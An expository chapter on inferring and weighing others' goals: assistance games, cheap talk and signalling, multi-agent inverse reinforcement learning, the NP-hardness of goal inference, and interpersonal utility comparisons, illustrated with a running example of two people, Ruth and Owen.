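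The best pair of strategies in an assistance game is the one the two players would choose if they could agree on a plan before the person learned θ. Ruth and Owen have made no such agreement, so Owen has to guess whether Ruth is teaching him or just making tea.

### Taking an action as a hint

Lazarski and Fernández Fisac (2026), in *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*, studied what a robot gains by assuming that a person is giving it hints. In their example, a person and a robot take turns building one of two shapes out of four blocks. Two blocks are already stacked. The wide shape needs two more blocks at the side, and the tall shape needs one at the side and one on top. The person places the third block and the robot places the fourth.

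Let *b* be the robot's initial probability that she wants the wide shape, and suppose it assumes that she acts as if alone. If she wants the wide shape, she will certainly place her block at the side. If she wants the tall one, she will do so half the time, because the order makes no difference. When the robot sees a block at the side, Bayes' rule gives

P(wide | side) = b / (b + ½(1 − b)) = 2b / (1 + b)

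With *b* = 0.2 this is only 1/3, so the robot puts the last block on top and completes the tall shape. If she had put her own block on top, the robot would have been certain that she wanted the tall shape. She therefore has no way to get the wide shape, and the same is true for any *b* below 1/3.

A robot that looks for hints reasons further that someone who wanted the tall shape could have put her block on top, removing all doubt without losing any reward. It therefore concludes from a block at the side that she wants the wide shape, whatever it believed before. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac proved that one round of such reasoning gives the best possible pair of strategies if the actions that signal different goals do not overlap and signalling does not reduce the person's reward. They left open the games in which one action is the best signal for several goals.

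Their proof assumes that the person reasons perfectly, and the robot can go wrong if she isn't hinting. When *b* is 0.2, as before, a robot that ignores hints always builds the tall shape and is right 80% of the time. A robot that looks for hints is always right if people hint, but right only 60% of the time if they don't, because half of those who want the tall shape put their block at the side. Looking for hints is better here only if more than half of the people who want the tall shape give one. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac reply to this kind of worry that a responsive robot leaves the person in control even if its model of her is wrong, because she can get either shape once she notices what the robot does after each move.

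### Willingness to help as evidence

Ruth may need to understand Owen's goal too. Butterfill (2012) argues in *Interacting Mindreaders* that people who can interact with someone can learn that person's goals in a way that an observer can't. For example, a new parent is struggling to get a twin pram onto a bus when a stranger takes hold of the front wheels, makes eye contact and smiles. The parent knows his own goal and can tell from her manner that she is about to join in, so he can infer that she too wants the pram on the bus.

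This helps most when her actions are hard to interpret. Suppose she starts tipping the pram in a way that he doesn't recognise as useful. Without her offer of help, he might think she was trying to get it off the bus so that she could board. Since she has offered, he has some reason to think that tipping is how one gets a pram on. An onlooker could reason in much the same way, but only if they already knew the parent's goal.

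The parent's inference depends on the stranger having guessed his goal correctly and being willing to pursue it. Butterfill contrasts a cook working through a pile of carrots in a tidy kitchen, whose goal any helper can see, with one surrounded by half-prepared ingredients, whose goal is harder to see. The parent can easily infer the stranger's goal only because she has already worked out his. Owen, as the helper, still has to work out the goal of the person he is helping. Butterfill's argument concerns what such evidence could justify, and he leaves open whether people reason this way.

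### Talk between people whose interests differ

Ruth could tell Owen what she wants. Economists call talk *cheap talk* when it commits nobody and has no direct effect on payoffs. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) examines how much cheap talk can convey when interests differ.

Suppose Owen is serving Ruth dinner. Her hunger θ is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, and only she knows it. Owen wants the portion *a* to match her hunger, so his loss is (θ − a)². Ruth wants a bit more, so her loss is (θ + b − a)², where *b* is her bias, say 0.1. If Owen took her reported hunger at face value, she would add 0.1 to it. If he subtracted 0.1, she would add 0.2, so he can't rely on any exact number she gives.

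A vaguer statement can still be credible. Suppose Ruth says only whether her appetite is small, meaning below some cutoff *x*, or large. Owen serves the midpoint of the range, which is x/2 or (1 + x)/2. At the cutoff she must be indifferent between the two portions, so the portion she would like best has to lie halfway between them:

x + b = ½ [x/2 + (1 + x)/2], which gives x = ½ − 2b

With *b* = 0.1 the cutoff is 0.3, and Owen serves 0.15 or 0.65. If Ruth's hunger is 0.25, she would like 0.35. That is closer to 0.15 than to 0.65, so she reports a small appetite. She can no longer exaggerate slightly, and claiming a large appetite would get her too much food.

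Sobel and Crawford proved that every equilibrium of their model has this form. (In an equilibrium, neither side can gain by changing strategy alone.) The speaker in effect reveals only which of several ranges the truth lies in. Wolitzky (2024, *Lecture 4*) shows that in this case each range is 4*b* wider than the one below it. Three ranges together are therefore more than 12*b* wide, so they fit between 0 and 1 only if *b* is below 1/12. With a bias of 0.1, at most two messages are possible. Once the bias reaches 0.25, the cutoff between the two ranges falls to zero, and Ruth's words convey nothing.

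Two messages still help a lot. Owen's expected loss is 0.083 if he knows nothing and 0.031 if he hears which range Ruth's hunger is in. Ruth's expected loss is 0.041, and it would be 0.01 if she could commit to telling the truth. Her temptation to exaggerate therefore hurts her as well as Owen.

None of this guarantees that they will communicate. There is always also a *babbling* equilibrium, in which Owen ignores what Ruth says and she has no reason to say anything meaningful.

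Cheap talk works well when nobody gains by lying. *Cheap Talk* (Dean, 2017) gives an example in which each villager gains 1 from a hunt, but only if everyone joins, and each has a private cost of hunting that may be slightly above 1. Without talk, nobody hunts, because the villagers with the highest costs stay home, which makes hunting riskier for the rest, so more of them stay home, and so on. If the villagers first say whether their cost is below 1, and hunt only if all of them say yes, none of them gains by lying. With three villagers and costs spread evenly between 0 and 1.1, the hunt goes ahead 75% of the time.

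A speaker with a strong bias may also be credible about matters the bias doesn't affect. Wolitzky describes a seller with two goods who wants the buyer to take one of them and doesn't care which. Her praise of either good is worthless, but she can truthfully say which one is better, and this raises the chance of a sale from 1/2 to 2/3. Similarly, Ruth might exaggerate how badly she wants a drink but be honest that she would rather have tea. Wolitzky warns that the seller may not stay honest if she secretly has even a slight preference for selling one of the goods.

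### What keeps a signal honest

The standard remedy for exaggeration is to make people show what they want by doing something that a liar would not find worthwhile. In the usual example, modelled in the textbook chapter *Signalling*, workers choose how much schooling to get to show employers how able they are. This can work if schooling is harder for less able workers, but the outcome is often inefficient because some of the workers' effort goes only into proving their ability.

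Sending an honest signal can also benefit the sender. Suppose a theatre gives free opera tickets to anyone who sits through a two-hour lecture on the composer. A ticket is worth 10 to an enthusiast and 4 to a tout who would resell it. The lecture would bore the tout, and he values avoiding it at 5, so he stays away. The enthusiast enjoys the lecture and attends. Attendance is therefore a reliable signal of enthusiasm.

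Számadó, Zachar and colleagues (2023), in *Honesty in signalling games is maintained by trade-offs rather than costs*, proved a general version of this for models of animal communication. They showed that an honest signal can have any cost in equilibrium, including a negative one. This contradicts the handicap principle, the long-held view among biologists that a signal must be costly to be honest. Honesty depends on how the sender's benefits and costs would change if she sent a different signal.

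A demonstration can work as a signal of this kind, because someone who pretends to prefer an option has to put up with it in the meantime. *Multi-Principal Assistance Games* (Fickinger, Zhuang and colleagues, 2020) applies this to a robot that serves several people and tries to maximise the sum of their payoffs, which gives each person a reason to mislead it. In the paper's model, people first show their preferences by choosing among options themselves. Misleading the robot then means choosing options they like less, which reduces the incentive to do it. The robot still has to put different people's payoffs on one scale, and this is also difficult when people exaggerate how much something matters to them.

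### Working out the goals of several agents at once

An observer who watches several agents react to one another faces two kinds of ambiguity, because the agents' rewards may allow several equilibria and many different rewards may be consistent with any one equilibrium.

In the Stag Hunt from the first section (1 each for hunting stag together, −1.2 for hunting it alone, 0 for hare), it is an equilibrium for both players to hunt stag, and also for both to hunt hare. A visitor who sees two people hunting hare every day can't conclude that they prefer it to hunting stag together, because each may only be afraid that the other won't hunt stag.

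Freihaut and Ramponi (2025) point out in *On Feasible Rewards in Multi-Agent Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that seeing two hunters hunt stag shows only that neither would gain by switching to hare while the other hunts stag. The payoffs from both hunting hare could be anything. They could be so low that stag is the better choice whatever the other hunter does, in which case the two don't need to trust each other. This ambiguity is worse than the one for a single agent, because a single agent's optimal policies are all equally good for it, while different equilibria of the same game can leave the players much better or worse off.

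*Entropy regularisation* can reduce the number of equilibria. It gives each player a bonus, with weight λ, for spreading its choices more evenly. The best response is then Boltzmann-rational with consistency 1/λ, so it gives every action a positive probability. In zero-sum games, where one player's gain is the other's loss, any positive λ makes the equilibrium unique. In a Stag Hunt, λ must also be large enough, a condition missing from Freihaut and Ramponi's statement that regularisation makes the equilibrium unique. With λ = 1, the game above has one equilibrium, in which each hunter chooses stag about 44.5% of the time. With λ = 0.1, it still has three, including one where both almost always hunt stag and one where they almost never do.

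Even when an equilibrium is unique, it reveals only average differences in payoff. From the 44.5%, an observer who knows λ can calculate that hunting stag is worth 0.22 less than hunting hare on average, given how often the other hunter chooses stag. The hunters' true payoffs fit this, since 0.445 × 1 − 0.555 × 1.2 is about −0.22. But the observer would see the same behaviour from two hunters for whom stag is worth 0.22 less than hare whatever the other does. Only the first pair would benefit from promising each other to hunt stag. Freihaut and Ramponi show that a second average can help. If two hunters have the same payoffs but different values of λ, and the observer knows both values, their behaviour reveals how much better or worse stag is than hare for each choice the other hunter could make, though still not all four payoffs.

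Liao, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Decoding Rewards in Competitive Games*, found the exact condition under which such averages are enough in a two-player zero-sum game. For each action *a* of the first player, they compare it with action 1:

average payoff of a − average payoff of 1 = λ log [P(a) / P(1)]

If the first player has *m* actions and the second has *n*, this gives *m* − 1 equations for the first and *n* − 1 for the second. A game in which each player has three actions has nine payoffs but only four equations. Liao and colleagues therefore assume that every payoff is a weighted sum of *d* features that the observer knows. They put the equations into a matrix with a row for each equation and a column for each feature. The weights are unique exactly when the matrix has rank *d*, which means that no column is a combination of the others. This requires *d* to be at most *m* + *n*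 − 2, but the rank can be lower than *d* even then. For example, a fee that the first player pays the second whatever either of them does produces a column of zeros, so no amount of play would reveal its weight.

Freihaut and Ramponi reach a similar result for zero-sum games in which each payoff is the sum of two parts, each depending on a different player's action. For a player with *k* actions, the matrix has rank *k* − 1, so the observer can recover the rewards of those actions up to a constant. But in a one-shot game with such payoffs, a player's best action doesn't depend on what the other does, which removes most of what makes games hard to interpret. Both results require the observer to know λ, which choices alone don't reveal. Since players in a zero-sum game have nothing to gain by cooperating, neither result helps an observer of the Stag Hunt.

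### When better understanding undermines cooperation

Suppose now that Ruth and Owen know each other's payoffs exactly and play a Prisoner's Dilemma ten times. In every round, each gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the other gets 0.

In the tenth round, each player does better by defecting, whatever the other does. Both can foresee this, so nothing they do in the ninth round will affect the tenth, and they have no reason to cooperate in the ninth either. The same argument, called *backward induction*, then applies to the eighth round and all the earlier ones. They defect throughout and get 10 each, when they could have had 30 each by cooperating.

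Each step back requires them to know more about each other. In the last round Ruth only has to be rational herself. In the ninth she has to know that Owen is rational, and in the eighth she has to know that he knows she is rational. If any of this knowledge is missing, the unravelling can stop.

A small doubt about whether the other agent will always defect may be enough to make cooperation worthwhile. Suppose Ruth thinks that Owen will, with probability *p*, cooperate in the first round and then copy her previous move, and that otherwise he will always defect. She could defect in every round, or she could cooperate first, copy his previous move after that, and defect in the last round whatever he did.

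| | Owen copies her | Owen always defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Ruth always defects** | 14 | 10 |
| **Ruth copies, then defects in round ten** | 32 | 9 |

Copying is better if 18*p* > 1 − *p*, so *p* only has to be above 1/19, or about 5%. If Owen is a calculating player and knows she has this doubt, he has a reason to behave like a copier for most of the game. Proving to her that he isn't one would leave both of them worse off.

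The collapse happens only if the players know both each other's goals and when the game will end. If every round had at least a 50% chance of being followed by another, two players who understood each other perfectly could keep cooperating by each threatening to defect permanently if the other ever defected. At exactly 50%, cooperating and defecting have the same expected total payoff from the current round on, 6. At any higher chance, cooperating is worth more.

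## Proofs about the computing cost of inferring goals

The theorems so far are about whether Owen could work out what Ruth wants from his observations if he had unlimited time to think. Even when he could, working it out may take too long to help her. Computer scientists have proved that goal inference in general is at least as hard as a large family of problems for which nobody knows a method that is always fast. They have also proved which restrictions make it manageable.

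### What NP-hard means

Suppose Owen is planning a party for 1,000 guests and wants to put ten people who all know each other at one table. If someone gives him ten names, he only has to check 45 pairs to see whether they all know each other. Finding such a group himself is harder, because there are about 2.6 × 10²³ ways to choose ten guests.

The class NP contains problems like this one, whose solutions are quick to check. A problem is *NP-hard* if a fast method for solving it would yield a fast method for every problem in NP. The party problem is NP-hard when the table can be any size. "Fast" here means that the method takes *polynomial* time, which grows no faster than some fixed power of the input's size n, such as n². The known methods for NP-hard problems take longer, typically *exponential* time such as 2ⁿ. *Mindshaping the world can make mindreading tractable* (Zeppi and Blokpoel,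 2017) compares polynomial and exponential times, using figures that correspond to 100,000 steps a second.

| Input size n | Time for n² steps | Time for 2ⁿ steps |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.25 milliseconds | 0.32 milliseconds |
| 10 | 1 millisecond | 10 milliseconds |
| 20 | 4 milliseconds | 10.5 seconds |
| 50 | 25 milliseconds | 357 years |
| 100 | 0.1 seconds | 4 × 10¹⁷ years |

Faster hardware helps little. A machine a million times faster would finish the exponential calculation for n = 50 in about three hours but would need 400 billion years for n = 100.

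All the hardness results below assume that P ≠ NP, meaning that some problems whose solutions can be checked quickly cannot be solved quickly. Most researchers believe this, but nobody has proved it since the question arose in 1971, as Maier (2026) notes in *117 Agents, 457 Checked Lemmas and No Answer Yet*. On 23 November 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI each released a proof of an algebraic analogue, VP ≠ VNP, which Aaronson (2026) describes in *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen* as a traditional warm-up for the main problem. Five days later, Basu and Sabin (2026) reported rumors of unpublished AI results in *Rumors swirl that AI models have already cracked math secrets too dangerous*, but still treated P versus NP as open.

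### Goals in combination

Van Rooij, Kwisthout and colleagues (2011), in *Intentional communication*, state the goal inference problem formally, building on the inverse planning model of Baker and colleagues. Time passes in steps, each with a state of the world and an action. The agent has goals G₁ to G_k, which stay the same throughout. Each action depends on the current state and on the goals, and each new state depends on the previous state and action. The observer knows all these probabilities, sees the actions *a* and the states *s*, and has to find the most probable combination of goals:

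g* = the g that maximises P(G = g | A = a, S = s)

If every combination has probability zero, the answer is that no goals explain what happened.

People often pursue several goals at once, so an observer has to consider combinations of goals. Van Rooij and colleagues give the example of a man who pauses to scratch his chin while tying his shoelaces, which is an inefficient way to tie laces but makes sense if he also has an itch. If Ruth could have only one of 20 possible goals at a time, Owen would have 20 explanations to compare, but if she can have any combination of them, he has 2²⁰, or about a million. With 40 possible goals, he has about a trillion.

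A problem with many candidate answers can still be easy, because a fast method may not have to check them all. To show that goal inference has no fast method (if P ≠ NP), van Rooij and colleagues turn the party problem into a goal inference problem. For each seat at the table, a block of yes-or-no goals encodes which guest sits there. For each pair of seats, there is an action the agent can take only if the guests in those seats know each other. Nine more actions ensure that nobody takes two seats. The observer sees all 54 actions and asks which goals best explain them. Any explanation with a probability above zero gives a list of ten guests who all know each other, so a fast method for inferring goals would also solve the party problem quickly.

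The construction also shows why the problem can be hard even when the observer has seen few actions. If the party grows from 1,000 guests to a million, the observer still sees 54 actions but must work out about 200 yes-or-no goals instead of 100.

### Which restrictions help

Zeppi and Blokpoel list the restrictions that make the problem *tractable*, meaning solvable in a reasonable time even when the rest of the input is large. It is tractable if the agent has few goals and each goal has few possible values. With three goals of four values each, Owen has only 64 explanations to compare. The problem is also tractable if each goal has few possible values and one explanation has most of the probability.

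Inferring an agent's goals remains intractable if only the number of goals or only the number of values each goal can take is limited, even when the observer sees few actions and the agent had few options each time. For example, five goals with 100 possible values each allow ten billion combinations.

Goals that Owen doesn't care about add to his work too. Suppose Ruth waves to him while cooking, and he only wants to know what the wave means. To find the probability of one meaning, he has to add up the probabilities for every combination of other things she might be doing with her hands. Van Rooij and colleagues proved that an unambiguous signal doesn't make this tractable on its own, but does if the sender also has few other goals at the time. Ruth can therefore help by putting down the spoon before she waves.

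Making oneself understood is even harder, because the sender has to find actions that both achieve her own goals and lead the receiver to the right conclusion. Van Rooij and colleagues proved that this is intractable even if she has few goals to achieve and few to communicate, although it becomes tractable if the sequence of actions is also short. In the paperclip game of the previous section, the person had three ways to teach the robot. If she had to plan ten actions, with five options for each, she would have almost ten million possible sequences to consider.

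### Settling for an approximate answer

People presumably don't compute exact probabilities, and many psychologists reply to these results that the mind approximates. Kwisthout, Wareham and van Rooij (2011) argue in *Bayesian Intractability is not an Ailment that Approximation Can Cure* that approximation alone doesn't remove the difficulty. They consider the general problem of finding the most probable explanation of some observations. Earlier work had proved that finding the best explanation is NP-hard, and so is finding one whose probability is close to the best. It is even NP-hard to find one whose probability exceeds a fixed threshold, however low.

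Random sampling can fail when there are too many combinations of goals to try. Suppose Ruth has 30 possible yes-or-no goals, and only one combination of them fits what she did. Someone who tries combinations at random will need about a billion attempts on average, and the failed attempts don't help them choose what to try next. Kwisthout (2016), in *The Parameterized Complexity of Approximate Inference in Bayesian Networks*, notes that sampling, like exact calculation, is intractable in general. An approximate answer may also be useless to a helper, because an explanation that is almost as probable as the best one can involve completely different goals.

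Yet programs that approximate such inferences often run quickly and give good answers. Kwisthout and colleagues explain that these programs succeed only on inputs with some helpful structure, such as a network of dependencies that is close to a tree. That structure also makes the exact calculation tractable. In the simplest case, each of Ruth's 40 possible goals affects a different action, so Owen can judge the goals one at a time, which takes 80 evaluations instead of a trillion. The inference gets harder when the same action could serve many goals.

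### Beliefs about beliefs

To infer a goal from an action, an observer often has to know what the agent believes. Suppose Owen moves the tea while Ruth is out. When she returns, she may open the old cupboard because she wants tea, even though there is none there. Owen may also need to know what Ruth believes about his beliefs, and many researchers suspected that this nested reasoning is what makes it so demanding to infer what others think and want.

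Van de Pol, van Rooij and Szymanik (2018), in *Parameterized Complexity of Theory of Mind Reasoning in Dynamic Epistemic Logic*, tested this suspicion mathematically. They represent a situation as a set of possible worlds, along with a record of which worlds each agent considers possible. They represent each change as a set of events that may have happened, along with a record of which events each agent considers possible. They update the situation by pairing every world with every event that could have occurred in it. The problem is to answer a yes-or-no question about the updated situation.

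They illustrate this with a standard test for young children. Sally puts a marble in a basket and leaves, and Anne moves it to a box. The step has two possible events, one in which the marble stays in the basket and one in which Anne moves it without Sally's knowledge. After the update, the marble is in the box and Anne knows this, but Sally still believes it is in the basket.

Van de Pol and colleagues proved that the general problem is *PSPACE-complete*. PSPACE contains every problem that an algorithm can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. It includes all of NP, and the hardest problems in PSPACE are called PSPACE-complete.

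They then examined the effect of limiting any of seven quantities: the number of agents, the number of basic facts, the size of the conditions attached to events, the number of possible events per step, the number of steps, the length of the question, and the *order* of the reasoning. "Ruth thinks the tea is finished" is first-order, and "Owen thinks that Ruth thinks the tea is finished" is second-order. Limiting the order didn't help, because the problem is NP-hard even for a first-order question about a single agent.

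The only combination of limits that van de Pol and colleagues proved sufficient to make the computation tractable is few steps with few possible events in each. Each step can multiply the number of worlds by the number of possible events. Starting from a single world, ten steps with two possible events each can give 1,024 worlds, and 30 steps can give over a billion. Van de Pol and colleagues conclude that the computing cost comes from reasoning about change in general, not from anything peculiar to reasoning about minds. They left two combinations of limits unresolved, so limiting the order of reasoning might still help when combined with several other limits. People may also find higher-order reasoning difficult for a different reason, such as limited working memory.

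### Norms that make people easier to read

The philosopher Tadeusz Zawidzki argues that people make mind-reading tractable by making themselves more alike. According to the *mindshaping* hypothesis, imitation, teaching, norms and rituals give members of a culture similar habits. Zeppi and Blokpoel restated these claimed effects as the limits studied in the complexity proofs.

| Claimed effect | What it limits | Does it make goal inference tractable? |
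|---|---|---|
| People share most of their intentions | Nothing, since the shared set can be huge | No |
| People behave in fewer different ways | Options per action | No known result |
| Rituals reduce the number of actions to interpret | Observed actions | No known result |
| Habits keep people to a few goals at a time | Number of goals | Only if each goal also has few values |
| Teaching and norms make behaviour less ambiguous | Uncertainty about the best explanation | Only if each goal also has few values |

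The last two effects are therefore the ones that reduce the computing cost of inferring goals, but both need a short list of possible values for each goal. Zeppi and Blokpoel found no mindshaping mechanism that supplies such a list. Some other process might pick out the relevant possibilities, but knowing what is relevant is itself a notoriously hard problem.

Some places may help narrow down the goals a person is likely to have. Someone who joins the queue at a railway ticket window almost certainly wants a ticket, so the clerk only has to find out where and when they want to travel. This works because the railway set up the window for one purpose, which is harder to do with a shared kitchen.

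The clerk can also ask for clarification. Van Arkel, Woensdregt and colleagues (2020) studied this option with simulations and complexity analysis in *A simple repair mechanism can alleviate computational demands of pragmatic reasoning*. Linguists use "repair" to mean sorting out a misunderstanding, for instance by asking the speaker to clarify. A listener who can do that doesn't have to work out every possible meaning in advance.

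### Treating others as short-sighted planners

Van Rooij and colleagues' observer starts out knowing how probable each action is given each combination of goals. In practice, someone has to calculate those probabilities, which takes additional computation. Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning usually calculates them by solving the agent's whole planning problem for every candidate goal, including for situations the agent never reaches.

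*Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents* (Zhi-Xuan, Mann and colleagues, 2020) avoids most of this work by assuming that the agent doesn't plan everything in advance either. The model agent searches for a plan until it reaches a randomly chosen limit. It then carries out the most promising partial plan it has found, and plans again when that plan ends or something unexpected happens.

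The observer's algorithm starts with a set of hypotheses, each consisting of a goal and a partial plan. When a new observation arrives, the algorithm extends only the plans that have run out or that don't cover the new situation. It then gives more weight to the hypotheses that predicted the observation well. So the observer plans only up to the point the agent has reached.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues compared their algorithm with a standard one in four simulated environments. In one, "doors, keys and gems", an agent moves through a maze to reach one of three gems, and each key opens only one door. The percentages below show how often each algorithm ranked the true goal first when given three quarters of the agent's path.

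| Environment | Possible goals | New algorithm: correct | Standard: correct | New: seconds per step | Standard: seconds per step |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taxi | 3 | 67% | 92% | 2.55 | 0.16 |
| Doors, keys and gems | 3 | 74% | 33% | 0.86 | 154 |
| Block words | 5 | 91% | 56% | 4.15 | 63.6 |
| Intrusion detection | 20 | 87% | 5% | 28.0 | 1,069 |

The standard algorithm did better in the taxi environment, which has only 125 states. In two of the larger environments it did no better than guessing, largely because it ran out of computing time before finishing its calculations. A version that received the agents' full paths in advance, which no real observer could have, ranked the true goal first more often than the new algorithm in all four environments at this stage. The new algorithm's advantage is therefore that it needs far less computing to get a reasonable answer.

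The new algorithm is also better at interpreting mistakes. In one test, the agent picked up a key, went on towards the blue gem, and had to go back for a second key. The new algorithm inferred that the agent wanted the blue gem. The standard one, even when given the full path, still assigned high probability to the yellow gem, because it treats each backward step as a random slip. In what Zhi-Xuan and colleagues call a pilot study, only eight people judged ten such paths. Their judgements had a correlation of 0.89 with the new algorithm's and 0.51 with the standard one's.

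These results are consistent with the hardness proofs, because the agent in these experiments had one goal from a list of at most 20, a case of few goals with few values each. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues describe the finite list as a limitation, because people can pursue an unlimited variety of goals.

### Hard in general, easy in a kitchen?

An NP-hardness proof rules out a method that is fast for every input, but a method may still be fast for typical inputs. The travelling salesperson problem, which involves finding a short route through a set of cities, is NP-hard, but as van de Pol and colleagues point out, it is almost trivial if the cities lie on a circle. Similarly, the behaviour in the party proof is nothing like what Owen sees in the morning. He may need to consider whether Ruth wants tea, is in a hurry, is trying not to wake anyone, is saving the milk, and wants company. Those five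 yes-or-no goals have 32 combinations, and most of the goals affect different actions.

People understand each other quickly despite the difficulty that the proofs establish. Van Rooij and colleagues argue that this mismatch shows that the general models are too general, and that a theory of everyday mind-reading has to specify what keeps it simple. They also proposed, but didn't run, an experiment based on the proofs. If people rely on the shortcuts that the proofs identify, communication should stay easy while only one of three quantities is large: the number of things the sender wants to convey, the number of her other goals, or the ambiguity of the signal. When two are large at once, people should slow down sharply or make more errors.

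Everyday inference is also harder than the model in other ways. Van Rooij and colleagues assume that the observer sees every relevant action and state and already knows which goals are possible. A real observer misses some of these actions and states, and has to think of the possible goals. *Infinite Ends from Finite Samples* (2024) points out that most computational models of human goal inference also start with a small, fixed set of goals and then estimate how likely each one is. A model that works well from a list of five goals may therefore be fast largely because the experimenter wrote the list.

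### When finding out is not worth the cost

Because inference takes effort, an agent also has to decide whether to attempt it. In the assurance game of the first section, learning Column's choice in advance was worth up to 0.5 to Row at even odds. If Column chooses C with probability *p*, it is worth up to

1 − max(1.1*p* − 0.1, 1 − *p*)

The 1 is what Row gets by always matching Column, and the second term is what Row can expect from the best guess. At *p* = 0.9, Row can expect 0.89 from choosing C, so perfect knowledge adds only 0.11 to Row's expected payoff. Mind-reading that takes more than 0.11 from that payoff leaves Row worse off than guessing, however accurate it is.

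Mind-reading is less useful when it is less accurate. Suppose Row can read Column correctly 80% of the time, whichever problem she chooses.

| Probability that Column chooses C | Expected payoff from the best guess | Value of perfect knowledge | Value of an 80% accurate reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.29 |
| 0.7 | 0.67 | 0.33 | 0.12 |
| 0.9 | 0.89 | 0.11 | 0 |

In the last row, the reading doesn't help Row, even if it takes no computing. A reading that points to D lowers the probability that Column chooses C from 0.9 to about 0.69. C is Row's better choice whenever that probability is above 0.52, so Row picks C whatever the reading is. The reading would have to be right more than 89% of the time to change Row's choice.

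Shared norms can therefore help people cooperate even if they don't make goal inference tractable. If everyone in Row's laboratory usually works on C, *p* may rise from 0.5 to 0.9, and Row loses little by not trying to infer Column's goal. But people who depart from the norm are then worse off. When Column chooses D, Row will be working on C and get −0.1.

Whether it is worth finding out Column's choice in advance depends on the stakes as well as the odds. If each unit of payoff is a year's work, 0.11 is almost six weeks, and a conversation with Column is clearly worth the time. Repeating the game adds nothing to this gain if Column makes the same choice in every round and Row can see it afterwards. Row then knows the choice after the first round anyway, so finding out in advance improves only the first payoff.

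## Theory of comparing how much different agents' goals matter

Even if an observer correctly infers what everyone wants, those preferences alone don't determine whose should prevail when people want different things.

Ruth and Owen are in a café with their friend Joan, who is going to order one breakfast for the two of them to share. Joan knows both of their utility functions.

| | A: tea and kippers | B: coffee and toast | C: tea and pancakes | D: coffee and cereal |
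|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Ruth** | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| **Owen** | 0 | 0.9 | 1 | 0.9 |

Ruth cares only about getting tea, and Owen mainly wants to avoid kippers. C would suit them both, but the café has run out of pancakes and cereal, so Joan has to choose between A and B. Ruth gains 1 from A and Owen gains 0.9 from B, so A seems better. But since neither scale has a natural zero or unit, Joan could just as well multiply all of Owen's numbers by ten, and B would then seem better, by 9 to 1.

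To decide, Joan needs an *interpersonal comparison*, a judgement that an outcome matters more to one person than another outcome does to someone else. Let *k* be how much one unit on Owen's scale counts relative to one unit on Ruth's. B is the better order if 0.9*k* is more than 1, so *k* must be above about 1.11. Joan can't get *k* from the table or from any record of what Owen and Ruth choose, because choices don't reveal how strongly one person wants something compared with another person.

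### Robbins's objection

In the 1930s the economist Lionel Robbins argued that science could not supply a number like *k*. *The Possibility of Social Choice* (Sen, 1999) quotes him as saying that "every mind is inscrutable to every other mind". Robbins traced his doubts to a story he retold in *Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility* (1938, reprinted 1997). After hearing the utilitarian principle explained, a high-caste Brahmin replied that he was ten times as capable of happiness as an untouchable nearby. Robbins had no sympathy with the Brahmin but could not think of a way to prove him wrong. He was willing to count everyone equally, as long as economists presented this as an ethical assumption, and he called the practical implications of the dispute "very slender".

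Many economists stopped comparing people's gains and losses and, from the 1940s, judged changes mostly by the *Pareto* criterion, under which a change is an improvement only if it benefits someone and harms nobody. The criterion doesn't help Joan, since switching from A to B harms Ruth and switching from B to A harms Owen.

Sen gives two replies to Robbins. One comes from the philosopher Donald Davidson, who doubted that people could understand much about other minds without comparing them with their own. If he was right, anyone who can infer what Owen wants has already started making comparisons. Sen's other reply is that rough comparisons can still be useful. Hardly anyone doubts that Nero gained less from the burning of Rome than all the other Romans together lost. Similarly, Joan doesn't need an exact *k*. If she is confident that it lies between 1.2 and 3, she can order the toast. If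 she can only narrow it to between 0.5 and 2, the comparison is too rough for this decision, though good enough for one with more lopsided stakes.

### Harsanyi's theorem

*Cardinal welfare, individualistic ethics, and interpersonal comparisons of utility* (Harsanyi, 1955) shows, without settling *k*, that under three assumptions an impartial decision maker must rank options by a weighted sum of people's utilities. The first is that each person's preferences between gambles satisfy the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms. The second is that the preferences the decision maker should have also satisfy them. The third is that the decision maker is indifferent between two options whenever everyone affected is.

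The café shows why. Let V be the value Joan puts on an outcome, and let V = 0 for an outcome worth 0 to both of her friends. Call an outcome worth 1 to Ruth and 0 to Owen "Ruth's treat", and one worth 0 to Ruth and 1 to Owen "Owen's treat". Coffee and toast is worth 0 to Ruth and 0.9 to Owen. Both of them would be indifferent between that and a gamble with a 90% chance of Owen's treat and a 10% chance of the outcome worth nothing to either. Joan must therefore be indifferent too, so V(toast) = 0.9 × V(Owen's treat). Applying the same reasoning to other outcomes gives

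V = V(Ruth's treat) × Ruth's utility + V(Owen's treat) × Owen's utility

The two weights are the values Joan puts on the two treats, and *k* is their ratio. The assumptions do not determine *k*. Harsanyi thought the weights could have an objective basis if we knew enough about the individuals, and would otherwise depend on value judgements.

Even the additive form is open to dispute. It requires Joan to be indifferent between giving each friend a utility of 0.5 for certain and tossing a coin to decide who gets a treat, although the coin toss always leaves one of them with nothing. Someone who cares about equality may reject that. The utilities also come from people's choices between gambles, so they reflect attitudes to risk, and treating them as measures of how well off people are requires a further assumption.

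### Which comparisons each rule needs

Joan could avoid comparisons by using only rankings, as in an election, but Kenneth Arrow proved in 1951 that no such method meets four mild conditions when there are at least three options. The method must produce a consistent group ranking whatever people's own rankings are. If everyone prefers one option to another, so must the group. The group's ranking of two options must depend only on how people rank those two, a condition called *independence of irrelevant alternatives*. No one person may dictate the result. Majority voting fails the first condition because three voters with the rankings XYZ, YZX and ZXY prefer X to Y, Y to Z and Z to X, each by two votes to one.

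Sen proved in 1970 that replacing the rankings with utility functions doesn't avoid Arrow's theorem if each person's scale remains separate. Adding even one kind of comparison between people does avoid it. Blackorby and Bossert (2004), in *Interpersonal comparisons of well-being*, consider these comparisons the most promising way to escape the theorem. Different ethical rules need different kinds of comparison, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory* explains.

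| Rule | What it favours | What one must be able to compare |
|---|---|---|
| Maximin | The highest welfare for whoever is worst off | Levels: who is worse off than whom |
| Utilitarian sum | The highest total welfare | Units: how large one person's gain is relative to another's loss |
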